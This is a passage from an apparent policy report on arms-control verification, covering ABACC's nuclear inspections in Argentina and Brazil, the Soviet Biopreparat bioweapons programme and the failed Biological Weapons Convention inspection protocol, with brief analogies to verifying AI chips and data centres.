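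American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed keeping informally to New START's limits for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed these discussions but American officials did not, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). FAS's *The Aftermath* pointed out that the reports also left unclear whether the arrangement would include any verification. A week after the treaty ended, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did.

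Washington wants the next agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and to deal with China's growing arsenal. The Pentagon estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads and expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. China says it will not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the two countries with the most weapons should make cuts first. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

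New START inspections required visas, flights and entry to sites. Either government could withhold these without breaking a seal or hiding a missile, so better detectors would not have saved the treaty. Inspectors could count warheads well enough, and Washington certified Russia's compliance for every year up to 2021. In January 2023, after almost three years without inspections, the State Department found Russia in breach of the treaty for refusing to allow them. It also said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022. Baker's proposals for checking AI chips rely on many of the same kinds of access, so a government could block those checks in the same way.

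For years the technical evidence about Soviet nuclear tests was open to argument, and officials who distrusted the Soviet Union could use the doubt as a reason not to ratify limits on testing. Once Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted progress, less than a year passed between the start of new talks in November 1987 and the explosion at Semipalatinsk. The Americans had been offering for years to use the verification method tried there, and Moscow was now willing to let them in.

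Some monitoring has survived because it does not depend on regular visits. Satellites still pass over Russian and American bases, and the seismic network still monitors for nuclear tests. Russia withdrew its ratification of the complete test ban in November 2023 but said it would keep operating the stations on its territory. These methods cannot replace the inspectors, because satellite images can show a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile inside carries. That number can change quickly. In February 2026 Gottemoeller warned the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia might add them faster.

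## How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear programmes

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites since the early 1990s. Each runs its own reactors, enriches its own uranium and keeps its own designs, while an agency they created together checks that neither is making a bomb. Their arrangement comes closer than any other nuclear case to sharing responsibility while keeping research separate.

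### Two secret enrichment programmes

Argentina and Brazil competed for decades to be South America's leading power. In 1951 the Argentine president, Juan Perón, falsely claimed that his scientists had mastered nuclear fusion, and Brazil responded by creating a nuclear research programme, according to Squassoni and Fite in *Brazil as Litmus Test*. Both countries later refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Argentine ambassador José María Ruda called "the disarmament of the disarmed".

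Outsiders worried most about *enrichment*, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Most power stations need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%, but the same type of plant can enrich uranium to either level. Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and announced it in November 1983. Brazil's military government had started its own secret programme in 1979, outside international safeguards. The navy developed *centrifuges*, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium gas, while the army planned a reactor well suited to making plutonium for weapons. In 2005 José Sarney, Brazil's president from 1985 to 1990, confirmed that the military had wanted a bomb to counter Argentina. Argentina apparently never decided to build one.

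Civilian governments took over in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the presidents began showing each other their most sensitive plants. Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina toured the Brazilian navy's pilot enrichment plant at Aramar in 1988. These tours could not prove that nothing was hidden elsewhere. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, exposed a nuclear test site that the military had secretly prepared at an air force base, and shovelled dirt into the test shaft.

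In November 1990 Argentina and Brazil announced a common system for accounting for nuclear material and began reciprocal inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 they signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosives in both countries and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC. That December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that brought in outside inspectors. It took effect in March 1994.

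### What happens in an inspection

Inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites. ABACC can call on about 50 inspectors from each country, who work for it only during assignments. The commission that runs it has two members from each country, and a Brazilian and an Argentine official jointly head each technical section. *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda* (Tropepi and Danese, 2025), a memorandum to the United Nations from the two countries' ambassadors, listed 51 sites in Argentina and 25 in Brazil, including five enrichment facilities. ABACC reported 119 inspections in 2025.

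ABACC needs far fewer inspectors than the consultants of 1946 expected inspection to take. This is partly because they had much bigger plants in mind, and partly because ABACC checks accounts and containers instead of supervising everyone who works at a plant.

Plant operators record how much uranium and plutonium they hold, receive and ship. ABACC collects these figures through the two governments, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a report of changes every month. It also works with the IAEA and the host country to choose *strategic points*, the places in each plant where inspectors can measure material or watch it pass. The four-party *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) limits IAEA inspectors on routine visits to these points and the relevant records. They give 24 hours' notice at plants with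 the most sensitive material and a week's notice elsewhere, but can make some visits unannounced.

At the plant, the inspectors compare the records with what is there. They count and weigh containers, check that seals are unbroken and take samples from containers chosen at random. ABACC and the IAEA sample the same containers at the same time, so neither has to accept the other's choice. The inspectors may not operate equipment and must ask the plant's staff to do it.

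They then calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

M = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of uranium, receives 1,000 and ships 980, it should have 420 left. If the inspectors find 418, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. This does not necessarily mean that any was stolen, since scales are imperfect and some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes. The inspectors have to judge whether these causes could explain the whole difference.

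Mutual inspection reassures Argentina and Brazil, but other countries might suspect the two of covering for each other. The IAEA therefore makes its own measurements and draws its own conclusions. The agreement also requires the IAEA to avoid needlessly repeating ABACC's work, and Squassoni and Fite point out that these two aims are in tension.

The agreement protects secrets in several ways. A country can insist that IAEA officials read sensitive plant designs on the country's own premises instead of receiving copies, and it can reject individual inspectors. It can also take uranium out of the normal checks to fuel a submarine, which matters because Brazil's navy wants a nuclear-powered one. The IAEA must be told the total amount and composition of the fuel, but it has no right to classified information about how the submarine uses it. While the fuel is in use, the IAEA therefore has less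 assurance about material that might be useful for a weapon.

### Hidden centrifuges at Resende

The hardest test of these protections came in 2004, when Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges designed by its navy. When IAEA inspectors arrived that spring, they found much of the equipment hidden behind panels about two metres high.

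Brazil said it was protecting an industrial secret, a centrifuge with a magnetic bearing at each end. It reportedly worried that two hours' notice of an inspection would not be enough time to cover the machines. In its view, inspectors needed to see only what went into the plant and what came out.

There is a good physical basis for this argument, because enrichment sorts uranium-235 but does not create or destroy it. Whatever enters in the *feed* must leave in either the enriched product or the waste:

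F × f = P × p + W × w

F, P and W are the weights of the feed, product and waste, and the lowercase letters are the share of uranium-235 in each. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium at 0.711% and turns it into 111 kilograms of fuel at 4% and 889 kilograms of waste at 0.3%. The feed contains 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235. The fuel contains 4.44 kilograms and the waste 2.67, for the same total. If the fuel and waste together contained only 6.1 kilograms, the operator would have to explain where the rest had gone. The inspectors can do this calculation without seeing a centrifuge.

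But the calculation would also balance if the operator fed in undeclared uranium and drew it off through a hidden pipe, because neither amount would appear in the accounts. The operator might also change the pipes between the centrifuges to produce more highly enriched uranium than it had declared. Inspectors therefore needed to see how the centrifuges were connected, though not how they worked.

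This distinction made a compromise possible. In October 2004 Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves while panels still hid the rest. The inspectors returned in November, and IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle that he said would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently keep the bearings covered in the first of the plant's four modules, but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for the later ones. The IAEA also planned extra seals and surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the centrifuges. The plant opened in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

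Critics doubted that Brazil was afraid of industrial spying. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (Milhollin and Palmer) argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuges came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge company whom Germany wanted for selling blueprints to Iraq. The paper cited evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil too. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2004) noted that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants. In Brazil's defence, the head of its nuclear commission told TerraDaily that inspectors had not objected to the same panels in front of the centrifuges at Aramar.

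The critics may have been right about Brazil's motive. But the inspectors had to find out whether uranium was going missing, and they did not need to know whether Brazil was hiding a new bearing or a stolen design to do so. A stolen design would still have mattered to anyone investigating the black market in centrifuges, and the settlement did not help them.

In the earlier test, the panels reduced S, the value of the secrets exposed, while the view of the pipes and the extra surveillance kept p, the chance of detection, reasonably high. The value of p is uncertain because Brazil and the IAEA did not publish the full arrangement. Critics also complained that the standard method for inspecting centrifuge plants did not measure how much each machine could enrich, so an operator could understate the plant's capacity and secretly use the rest. Even so, no evidence of diversion at Resende has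 become public.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

All this applies only to plants that inspectors know about. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before the 1991 Gulf War the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, mainly reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The accounts for this material were in order, but Iraq was also working secretly on several ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not routinely enter. The scale of this work became clear only after Iraq lost the war.

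Baker concludes that Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons despite the inspections because the IAEA's system at the time focused on declared sites. More cameras or better seals at those sites would not have helped.

The IAEA could request *special inspections* elsewhere, and the four-party agreement includes a similar right. But the government concerned has to agree to the extra access, and if it refuses, the dispute goes to the IAEA's board or to arbitration, so a request amounts to a public accusation. When the IAEA requested a special inspection of two North Korean sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

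In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model *Additional Protocol*, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Governments that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take *environmental samples*, such as swabs of dust to check for traces of enriched uranium. The host can still insist on managed access. Baker notes that the IAEA investigates suspicious sites much more often under these protocols because doing so is politically easier. The IAEA still relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

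Neither Argentina nor Brazil has accepted an Additional Protocol. In 2004 a Brazilian diplomat said that an open democracy with a strong record of compliance did not need one. Since June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, has treated the four-party agreement as politically equivalent to an Additional Protocol, according to a Brazilian defence document in the Cyber Policy Portal. However, the agreement does not give inspectors the same powers.

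A dispute in 2005 showed why those powers matter. A former head of Brazil's atomic energy agency claimed that the military had kept working on a bomb after Collor ended the programme, and had obtained enriched uranium for it. The government vehemently denied this. Inspections of declared sites could not have disproved the claim, and if it was true, the military had hidden the work from the Argentines. The two countries trust each other about secret sites mainly because they have little reason to want a bomb.

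### How far the case travels

By 1991 both Argentina and Brazil had civilian governments that wanted to bring their armed forces' nuclear projects under control. Neither country had a bomb to give up, and neither feared an invasion by the other. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016) contrasts them with India and Pakistan, whose hostility drives a nuclear arms race. The inspections mostly confirmed a decision both governments had already made. These conditions are the main reason to be careful about applying the case to the United States and China.

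Brazil gives much of the credit to democracy. In a speech the United Nations published as *Status de Observador para la Agencia Brasileño-Argentina de Contabilidad y Control* (2025), its delegation said that the democratic transition of the 1980s had saved South America from dangerous proliferation. But Argentina and Brazil also had a common interest in keeping their nuclear industries despite pressure from Washington, so democracy can't be the whole explanation. Mutual inspection let them reassure the world without first joining a treaty they considered unfair.

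Nobody has successfully copied the arrangement. North and South Korea agreed in 1992 to inspect each other's nuclear sites, but they could not settle the rules and never carried out an inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union were much more hostile to each other than Argentina and Brazil, yet they managed to inspect each other's missiles. Their inspectors counted finished weapons and stayed out of the laboratories and factories, whereas ABACC's inspectors go inside the plants that make the dangerous material.

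The inspection methods seem easier to transfer to AI than the political conditions. The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres, take measurements together, and examine what enters and leaves a system without seeing its inner workings. An outside body could reassure everyone else.

AI would be harder to account for, however. Diverting uranium from a plant leaves a gap in the accounts, whereas someone can copy a model's weights without anything going missing. Chips are more like uranium because inspectors can count them, but inspectors could miss an undeclared data centre, just as they missed Iraq's undeclared enrichment work. The political differences are even greater. In 1991 neither Argentina nor Brazil expected to gain much by cheating, while many officials in Washington and Beijing believe that a secret lead in AI could be very valuable.

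## The biological weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

Argentina and Brazil can inspect each other's nuclear plants, but the countries that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had to trust each other to comply. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of its three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain, yet it secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

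### What the convention bans

Members may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". *Toxins* are poisons that living things produce, and *prophylactic* means preventing disease, for example with vaccines. Members also may not have weapons or equipment designed to spread these agents for hostile purposes. Members had nine months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned using biological weapons in war, but not possessing them.

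Whether something breaks the ban depends on its purpose. The convention has no list of forbidden germs and sets no maximum amounts, and its main article does not mention research. A government may grow anthrax to make a vaccine or test a gas mask, even in a secret military laboratory. Someone who finds a flask of anthrax therefore has to find out how much more there is and what it is for. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, any ground-launched missile in the banned range was a violation, whatever its purpose.

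A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. All members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the Soviet Union could veto one. The convention did not provide for inspectors or an agency to employ them.

### Why it had no inspectors

Governments had tried for years to ban chemical and biological weapons together. In July 1969 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. According to the US State Department's history of the convention, the United States supported the proposal because biological weapons seemed to present fewer problems than chemical ones. Many countries kept chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack, and they would want reliable proof that others were disarming too.

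On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological warfare and restricted the American programme to defensive research, such as immunisation. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins. The Soviet Union insisted on including chemical weapons until March 1971, when it suddenly accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone. That August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, and in December the UN General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate.

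Leaving out inspectors made some sense for the United States. It had already decided to give up these weapons, so the treaty required it to give up nothing more and might restrain others. The Soviet Union was still refusing foreign inspectors, and demanding them would probably have ended the talks. In the earlier test's terms, the Americans seem to have assumed that the gain from cheating, G, was small, in which case even a low chance of detection, p, would be enough. But they were judging G by how much the weapons were worth to the United States.

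### Biopreparat

The Soviet government thought biological weapons were very valuable. Around the time Nixon closed the American programme, it decided to build a large one based on new biotechnology (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). It was especially interested in *recombinant DNA*, the technique of moving genes from one organism to another.

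The United States may have unintentionally encouraged this decision through a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose history FAS summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Soviet leaders who believed this could justify their own programme as keeping up with the United States.

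In 1973, a year after signing the convention, Moscow set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Its institutes worked to make germs more effective as weapons and to develop new ones. Kenneth Alibek, its first deputy director from 1988 to 1992, told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he also said that Biopreparat made up more than half of the programme, which would put the total at fewer than 64,000 people. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly describes five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

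### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. Infected meat causes anthrax of the gut, while airborne spores enter through the lungs. The victims' organs could therefore have helped to show which explanation was right, but the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

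The Soviet explanation convinced some good scientists. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak visited the United States and reported 96 cases, 79 of them supposedly intestinal. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

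*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the event without the hospital records. The team took names from gravestones and from a list the Russian government used to compensate families, and had notes on 42 autopsies, which pathologists had kept. Relatives told them where the victims had lived and worked. The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them had lived, worked or attended classes in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

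Five of the patients normally spent their days elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes at a base next to Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month. The first people fell ill two days later. From this evidence, the team concluded that the spores escaped on 2 April. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it.

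Meselson and colleagues proved that the anthrax came from the compound, but not what people there were doing with it. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the convention allows. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". A few months later the chairman of Yeltsin's disarmament committee said he doubted that explanation.

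### What the defectors disclosed

By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence had a lot of evidence of a Soviet programme, but not enough to make their leaders act. That changed in late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He was a senior research director at Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad and could describe from personal knowledge the work done there and at several other institutes. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's account.

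Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. He had seen far more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik had, and he had helped host the first Western visitors. He confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors before and during their visits.

The best account of those visits is by David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who went on all of them. VERTIC, a London research group that studies verification, published it in its *Verification Yearbook 2002*. Kelly also inspected Iraqi sites for the United Nations in the 1990s, and he noticed the same pattern in both countries. Each government denied everything until an important defector gave a credible account of its programme, and then admitted part of it.

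### What the visitors saw

In 1990 Gorbachev invited an American and British team to Biopreparat. The three governments then had to negotiate which sites the team would visit, how long it would stay, what it could record and which vaccinations it needed. The talks gave the institutes time to remove evidence and prepare cover stories. The team visited four institutes in January 1991. It relied heavily on Pasechnik's information to choose the institutes and to judge what its hosts said.

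| Site and date | What the visitors found | What their hosts said or did |
|---|---|---|
| **Obolensk, 1991** | A chamber for testing how explosions spread germs through the air | Blocked a close look at it, and closed the plague laboratories on quarantine grounds |
| **Koltsovo, 1991** | Technicians who admitted to research on smallpox | Senior officials contradicted the technicians |
| **Leningrad, 1991** | Test chambers and enclosed milling machines | Said that the chambers were for farming projects and the mills ground salt |
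| **Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, 1993–94** | Signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large production lines in reinforced buildings and space for filling weapons | Refused access to neighbouring organisations unless the team gave up visits elsewhere |

A Soviet team visited four American sites in December 1991. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, it saw decaying storage bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons, left over from the programme Nixon had ended. The Soviets claimed that the United States was keeping these in reserve. Kelly considered this an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations.

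In September 1992 the three governments issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Statement, to set firmer terms for the visits. Russia said that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. According to the text in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with "unrestricted access", sampling, interviews and recordings. After the first of these visits, Russia would make similar visits to American and British sites. For military sites, however, the governments agreed only to set up a working group to discuss visits.

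The promise of unrestricted access lasted only until May 1993, when the governments agreed on rules that limited sampling and recording to protect commercial secrets. Visitors were supposed to give only 24 hours' notice, but because travel in Russia was difficult, they often announced a Monday visit on the Friday before. They could visit only four sites in each round. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other suspicious organisations shared the location, but Russia counted each as a separate site, so visitors had no right to enter a neighbouring building that worried them.

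Yeltsin's investigation of Pasechnik's old institute was also disappointing. In November 1992 a commission of senior Russian academics met there, with American and British observers. The commission looked on while the observers asked the questions, then concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper.

### Russian visitors at Pfizer

In early 1994 Russia used its right to visit Western sites, choosing private companies as well as a government laboratory. Its inspectors went to two Pfizer sites in the United States and to Evans Medical in Liverpool. One of the Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana, had been a plant for producing anthrax and filling weapons at the end of the Second World War, and it still had the old equipment. The Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax, when in fact it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British soldiers before the 1991 Gulf War. The company gave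 the visitors good access and convinced Kelly, at least, that it had nothing to hide.

Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm Pfizer's business, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. The industry's opposition later contributed to the US government's rejection of a protocol on inspection.

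Kelly saw the Russian demand for equal access as a diversion. The United States and Britain had strong evidence against Russia, and Russia had none against them. He thought tougher negotiation might have avoided the return visits, but he acknowledged that they kept the process going and probably made the first visits easier for Soviet laboratory directors to accept. Equal access is also normal in arms control. When Russian officers counted warheads at an American missile base, the secrets at risk belonged to the government that wanted the treaty. The problem at Pfizer was that the government got the benefit, B, while the company bore the harm from exposed secrets, S.

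Meanwhile, the three sides were still arguing about military sites. At a meeting in London in April 1994, the Americans and British described their own past weapons programmes in confidence, but Russia did not reciprocate. Its presentation in Moscow that autumn fell well short of what the Americans and British expected. The parties never agreed on access to the Russian military laboratories, where much of the most important work had probably taken place. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American Secretary of State about the process and received no reply.

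The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said, helped to get some equipment at Obolensk dismantled, and encouraged Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. But they did not establish whether Russia had stopped. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the programme Russia dismantled.

### Why nobody could settle the question

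Weapons work and vaccine work use much of the same equipment, including tanks for growing germs. A laboratory that tests protective masks may also need a chamber for spraying germs into the air. Alibek (2000) pointed out that weapons makers can use the techniques and equipment of ordinary biotechnology. Defensive research can also give a government knowledge it could use for attack, as *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* notes of anthrax vaccines. An article in openDemocracy concludes that inspectors' findings at a biotechnology site may therefore be inconclusive. Secrecy at a military site does not prove a violation either, because the convention permits defensive research.

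Biological weapons also do not require large sites. Meselson's team estimated that the Sverdlovsk release involved somewhere between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. A laboratory does not need to keep much in stock either, because bacteria multiply:

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

N₀ is the starting amount, t is the time and d is how long the bacteria take to double. If, for illustration, they double every hour and have enough food, one milligram becomes about a kilogram in 20 hours. This growth is why the kind of accounting used for uranium at Resende fails here. A biologist can take a tiny sample from a culture and grow it elsewhere without leaving a shortage at the original laboratory.

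The same property makes evidence easy to remove. A laboratory can sterilise its tanks, destroy its cultures and keep one vial to start again. Buildings are harder to hide, which is why the most useful evidence at Berdsk and Omutninsk came from reinforced production halls and space for weapons-filling lines. A smaller programme might not need such facilities. Although the Soviet programme was enormous, outsiders did not learn its full size until insiders told them, because so many of its sites could pass for civilian institutes.

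A laboratory's refusal to admit visitors is very weak evidence of guilt when innocent laboratories also have reasons to keep them out. Suppose that 80% of innocent laboratories and 90% of guilty ones would refuse to show a certain room. After a refusal, an observer who had put the chance of cheating at 50% should raise it only to about 53% (0.9/(0.9 + 0.8)). In practice, each side treated the other's secrecy as strong evidence of guilt. The Americans and British happened to be right about the Soviet Union. Soviet officials who believed the United States still had a weapons programme were wrong, but they had no inspection system that could have corrected them. Kelly warned that a host who abuses managed access by covering up too much can create new suspicion.

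Better inspection would not have solved everything. By 1992 the American and British governments knew that the Soviet Union had cheated, but they were also trying to help Russia through the Soviet collapse, and they had to weigh biological weapons against issues on which they expected more progress. The loss from being caught, L, was therefore small. Russia could admit to the past programme, keep its military laboratories closed to outsiders and still receive Western help.

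AI research shares several of these features. It is dual use, and model weights are as easy to copy as a culture and even quicker to destroy. Most leading laboratories also belong to companies that, like Pfizer, have valuable secrets. The main difference is size, since training the most advanced models takes large data centres, though running a stolen copy takes much less hardware.

### The case that the ban worked anyway

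The convention's defenders can reasonably point out that very few countries have built biological weapons, even though the technology has become cheaper and more widespread. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*, counts 189 member states and credits the treaty with creating a strong norm against such weapons. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, concedes that it lacks formal verification. But in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he writes that it played a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many people had feared.

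A norm can constrain governments even without inspectors. A government that breaks the ban has to hide the work from its own citizens and risk a scientist like Pasechnik exposing it. It cannot parade the weapons or openly threaten anyone with them. The treaty also let Bush and Thatcher object that the Soviet programme broke a promise, not only that it was dangerous. It gave reformers a legal basis for acting too, and in April 1992 Yeltsin decreed that Russia had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations and that any programme violating the convention was illegal.

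It is harder to show that the ban caused the restraint. Nixon gave up the American weapons more than two years before the convention opened for signature, and Britain, Canada and Sweden said at the time that they had none. Germs act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, so many governments may never have wanted biological weapons. The ban probably helped most by keeping such governments from changing their minds. It did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons badly and believed that the United States had them too.

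## The attempts to add inspection to the biological weapons ban

Governments try to make up for the convention's lack of inspectors by exchanging annual declarations about their laboratories, but nobody checks these. Since 1991 they have also held several rounds of talks about inspection. In 2001 the talks produced a complete draft agreement, which the United States rejected.

### Declarations that nobody checks

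The convention's members meet about every five years to review it. At the second review, in 1986, they agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Each government was to report its laboratories for the most dangerous germs and any unusual outbreaks of disease, and to encourage its scientists to publish their work and meet foreign colleagues. In 1991 the members added forms on national laws, vaccine factories and any weapons or defence programme since 1946. A government with a defence programme also has to give its aims and funding and describe its main sites, including the number of staff and the floor area of the laboratories.

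For many years most members filed no declaration. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about 60% of the membership, and 101 by mid-August 2025. UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024) explains that each government decides whether to make its declaration public. Through the 2010s only a minority made theirs public, so independent scientists could not check most declarations against what they knew about a country's laboratories.

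A declaration is good evidence only if a government with something to hide would find it hard to write the same one. The Soviet Union filed declarations from 1987, while Biopreparat was making weapons. In 1992 Russia used the new form on past programmes to admit that the Soviet programme had existed, but it left out a great deal, and other members had no right to inspect. The American and Soviet missile lists were more useful because inspectors could choose a base and count the missiles there.

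Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, add that few people analyse the declarations, and that there are doubts about how complete and accurate they are. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a test of what even honest and complete declarations would reveal. Researchers from VERTIC and King's College London imagined several weapons programmes, traced each from obtaining a germ to building a weapon, and listed the signs an outsider might notice. The convention's forms did not capture all of these signs.

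Filling in the forms has some value for the government that does it, because officials have to find out what their own country's laboratories are doing, and ministries that rarely talk about biological weapons have to discuss them. But the forms are hard to improve, since fewer governments may reply if members ask for more detail, and the replies will be less useful if they ask for less.

### Six years of talks on inspection

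After the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons, the convention's members asked a group of government experts to study how inspectors might check compliance. The group, known as VEREX, assessed 21 measures in 1992 and 1993. Some can be carried out from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, tracking trade in equipment and watching sites by satellite. Others require inspectors on site to interview staff, inspect key equipment, audit records, take samples, examine workers' medical histories or monitor a plant permanently.

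The experts found no single measure that would be enough, but they concluded that combinations of measures would strengthen the convention. They also warned that some of the technology was immature or not yet on sale. Combining checks makes deception harder than relying on either one alone. If a factory declares that it makes animal vaccine, for example, a visitor could confirm that it has the tanks to do so, and an auditor could compare the nutrients it bought with the vaccine it sold.

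In 1994 the members set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and the group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022) describes how slowly the negotiations went. It is by Revill, Borrie and Lennane, two of whom took part as diplomats. The negotiators put disputed wording in square brackets, and their last draft still contained more than 1,000 pairs of them. In 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text without brackets.

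Tóth's text had three main parts. Governments would have to declare defence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain work with listed germs. A new international organisation would send small teams to randomly chosen declared sites. These visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations and did not imply suspicion. If a government suspected a violation, it could request a *challenge investigation* of a site, declared or not, or of an outbreak that might have come from a weapon.

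### Why the United States said no

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the protocol and that no redrafting would fix it. He said it would not catch cheats and would put company secrets and national security at risk.

The argument about catching cheats is easier to follow if the chance of detection, p, is split into three parts:

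p = d × v × r

The chance that inspections detect weapons work is p = d × v × r, where d is the chance that the work takes place at a declared site, v the chance that inspectors visit that site, and r the chance that they recognise what they see. If, for illustration, d is one half, v is one in ten and r is one in five, then p is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%, which is far too low to deter a government that badly wants the weapons. The Americans had good reason to think that r was low, because experienced visitors to Soviet institutes had struggled to prove anything even with a defector's help.

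Drug companies feared that visitors would steal their bacteria. A firm may spend years breeding a strain that produces a medicine efficiently, and a visitor who took a few living cells could grow more. Companies also feared that a visit would make the public suspect them of making weapons. The Russian inspection of Pfizer in 1994 had already alarmed them.

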